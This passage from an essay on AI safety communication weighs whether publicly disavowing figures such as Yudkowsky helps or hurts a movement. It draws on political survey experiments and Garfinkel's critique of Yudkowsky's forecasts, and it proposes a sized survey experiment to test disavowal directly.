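A link to Trump reduced Mitchell's support among Democrats, but publicly breaking with Trump didn't increase it. If this pattern is general, disavowing someone is unlikely to win support. But Democrats may not have connected Mitchell with Trump beforehand, so there was no damage to repair, as in the Reebok case. Or the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers divided their respondents among several descriptions of Mitchell, and if two of the groups had 200 people each, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 10 points between them.

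The direct parallel in AI safety would be Yudkowsky denouncing a policy institute as too timid, the way some campaigners have denounced Open Philanthropy. Judging by the Trump result, this probably wouldn't make the institute more popular with people who dislike Yudkowsky.

Condemning someone by name may also do little harm to that person. *Re-stigmatizing the radical right* reports a survey experiment in Spain that tried three ways of attaching more stigma to a radical right party and didn't show that any of them worked. This suggests that Yudkowsky would lose few supporters if a researcher disavowed him, which might please a researcher who wants to protect the field's reputation but would disappoint one who hopes to reduce his influence.

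How people receive a denial also depends on whose side they are on. PsyPost's *Partisanship trumps ethics* describes three experiments on politicians accused of misconduct, the largest with 1,771 participants. Participants read about a fictitious politician, Douglas Courser, in scandals such as tax evasion or a drunk-driving cover-up. Voters preferred politicians who denied misconduct, and their party loyalties shaped how they took the denial. The comparison is loose, because Courser was defending himself rather than disavowing someone else. But a group that judges a statement by its own supporters' response could be misled, since they may approve of a denial that convinces nobody else.

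### Criticising Yudkowsky without condemning him

People in AI safety have been publicly distancing themselves from Yudkowsky for years without condemning him. In 2022, Yudkowsky began writing that humanity was almost certain to die and could at best do so "with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argued that Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should count for no more than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel didn't ask readers to ignore Yudkowsky, and he thought AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

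Garfinkel was partly concerned with reputation. He worried that a community with exaggerated expectations of doom could come across as "irrational, cultish, or potentially even threatening", and then struggle to recruit or keep people. He also worried about newcomers, who were frightened by Yudkowsky's writing and might not know how much others in the field disagreed with him.

Most of the post is about Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster:

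- In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a small team having a few key insights and building, in a basement, an AI that could rewrite itself. Under questioning, he thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week.

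Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had treated several early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive when they had serious gaps. One of these arguments uses a mathematical theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Later critics, including Rohin Shah, argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about AI behavior.

Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would look better. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 50 predictions with 90% confidence would still get about five wrong, and a critic could collect those five. The 1999 and 2001 predictions are also very old. Garfinkel replies that they resemble Yudkowsky's current view, since each involved extreme confidence about a new technology, and that people's habits of thought at 20 are a fair guide to how they will think later. The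 examples justify some caution about Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but they can't show that he is wrong about AI.

One part of the 2008 prediction, that AI would help to improve AI, has gained some support since 2022. METR estimates that Anthropic's own AI is doing much to speed up the company's research. But this is happening at companies with vast computing power, which Garfinkel thought progress required, rather than in a basement.

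Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes and disavowed all his work from before 2003. Garfinkel wasn't satisfied, because those writings mostly explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to see the danger of AI and didn't address his habit of making overconfident predictions. The Algemeiner similarly demands that politicians identify what they got wrong and say what changed.

Garfinkel's way of naming Yudkowsky had several advantages. His readers already knew who Yudkowsky was, so the post didn't create a connection that they hadn't made. Garfinkel specified which of Yudkowsky's judgements he distrusted and told readers to consider Yudkowsky's arguments for themselves. He also estimated about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something, and he later added a clarification from Shah and a link to his own reflections on what he had got right and wrong. The risk is that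 a critic of AI safety could write an article that leaves out these qualifications and presents the failed predictions as the record of the whole field.

#### Is Yudkowsky a poor spokesman?

Others object more to how Yudkowsky presents his beliefs than to the beliefs themselves. Holly Elmore thinks his public behaviour makes her work more difficult. Another critic, who shares his fear of extinction, asked him on EA's online forum to stop making public appearances. The critic was responding to an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in which Yudkowsky accepted $10,000 to debate an anonymous "AI lab director" who interrupted him and yelled and swore at him.

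The critic conceded that Yudkowsky may have seemed the saner of the two, but argued that respected people protect their reputations by being careful about whom they debate. The critic also objected to Yudkowsky's flamboyant hats and outfits, which give journalists an easy subject, and thought they were riskier for someone with no formal credentials and little charisma than for most people. Yudkowsky has said that if it ever looked like a matter of life and death, he might change, but would more likely withdraw from public view.

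The evidence that Yudkowsky puts people off is thin. A critic cites a poll on a forum for fans of the podcaster Sam Harris, in which 300 of 571 people (53%) said that nobody should take him seriously. The voters were self-selected and may have been judging his opinions rather than his manner. Without the same poll about Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, we also can't tell whether 53% is unusually high for someone who predicts human extinction.

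Some evidence suggests that Yudkowsky does persuade people, but it mostly concerns his writing. His book with Nate Soares reportedly convinced a congressman and won praise from most of the national security professionals who were asked to endorse it. The critic may not disagree, having said they hoped Yudkowsky would keep writing. The evidence and the criticism could both be right if he is persuasive in print but less so on camera.

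Even a poor spokesman might be better than none. If Yudkowsky withdrew, some of his invitations would go to scientists with better credentials, but podcasts that want a dramatic debate might invite someone more extreme or nobody at all. A survey experiment couldn't show who would replace him, but it could cheaply test how the speaker affects opinion by showing people the same two-minute argument from Yudkowsky, Bengio or an unknown researcher, and then asking what they thought of AI safety.

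The public request also shows how awkward naming someone can be. Its readers learned about an embarrassing debate that many had probably never watched, and saw a photograph of the outfit. A private message would have avoided that, but outsiders would not have learned what the rest of the field thinks.

### An experiment on disavowal in AI safety

Researchers could test disavowal directly. Everyone in the experiment would read a short description of AI safety. A control group would read nothing else, and the other participants would also read about a well-known AI safety researcher who had called for attacks on data centres. Researchers would divide those participants at random into three groups:

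- One group would read no response from anyone else in the field.
- Another would read a general condemnation, such as "We oppose all violence."
- The last would read a statement rejecting the researcher's views by name.

Everyone would then say whether they had a favourable view of people who work in AI safety. This design would measure spillover and any repair, and comparing the last two groups would show whether naming the person made a difference.

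Suppose that 50% of the control group are favourable and that the incident reduces this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 95% standard, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people

or 6,240 in all four. That is affordable, but it would only reliably detect a disavowal that repaired all the damage. If a disavowal repaired half of it, the researchers would have to tell 47.5% from 45%, which takes about 6,230 people per group and 24,900 in total. That is roughly half the size of the survey YouGov ran for Anthropic in 2025. Telling a named disavowal from a general one could take even more, because the difference between them may be smaller still.

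Asking for a rating instead of a yes or no would make the experiment cheaper. If opinions follow a bell curve, a fall from 50% to 45% corresponds to a shift of about 0.126 standard deviations, and detecting that on a fine-grained scale takes

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.126² ≈ 990 people

per group, over a third fewer. Using an invented researcher would also reduce noise, since nobody would have an earlier opinion of him, though a later version would have to use a real name to find out whether the result holds for someone like Yudkowsky.

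Two additions would test the findings from elsewhere. Half of the participants could first read an article connecting the researcher with the organisation that disavows him, which would test Roehm and Tybout's result. If it holds for AI safety, naming him should help with these participants and do harm with the others. Asking participants a week later what the organisation had said about him would test whether they forget the "not". If 81% of them came back, as in the survey about Just Stop Oil's motorway protests, each group would need about 1,920 people at the start to finish with 1,560.

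This would still measure only the general public. Journalists, officials and donors would need a separate experiment, and there are far fewer of them to recruit. With 300 congressional staff in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 11 points or more.
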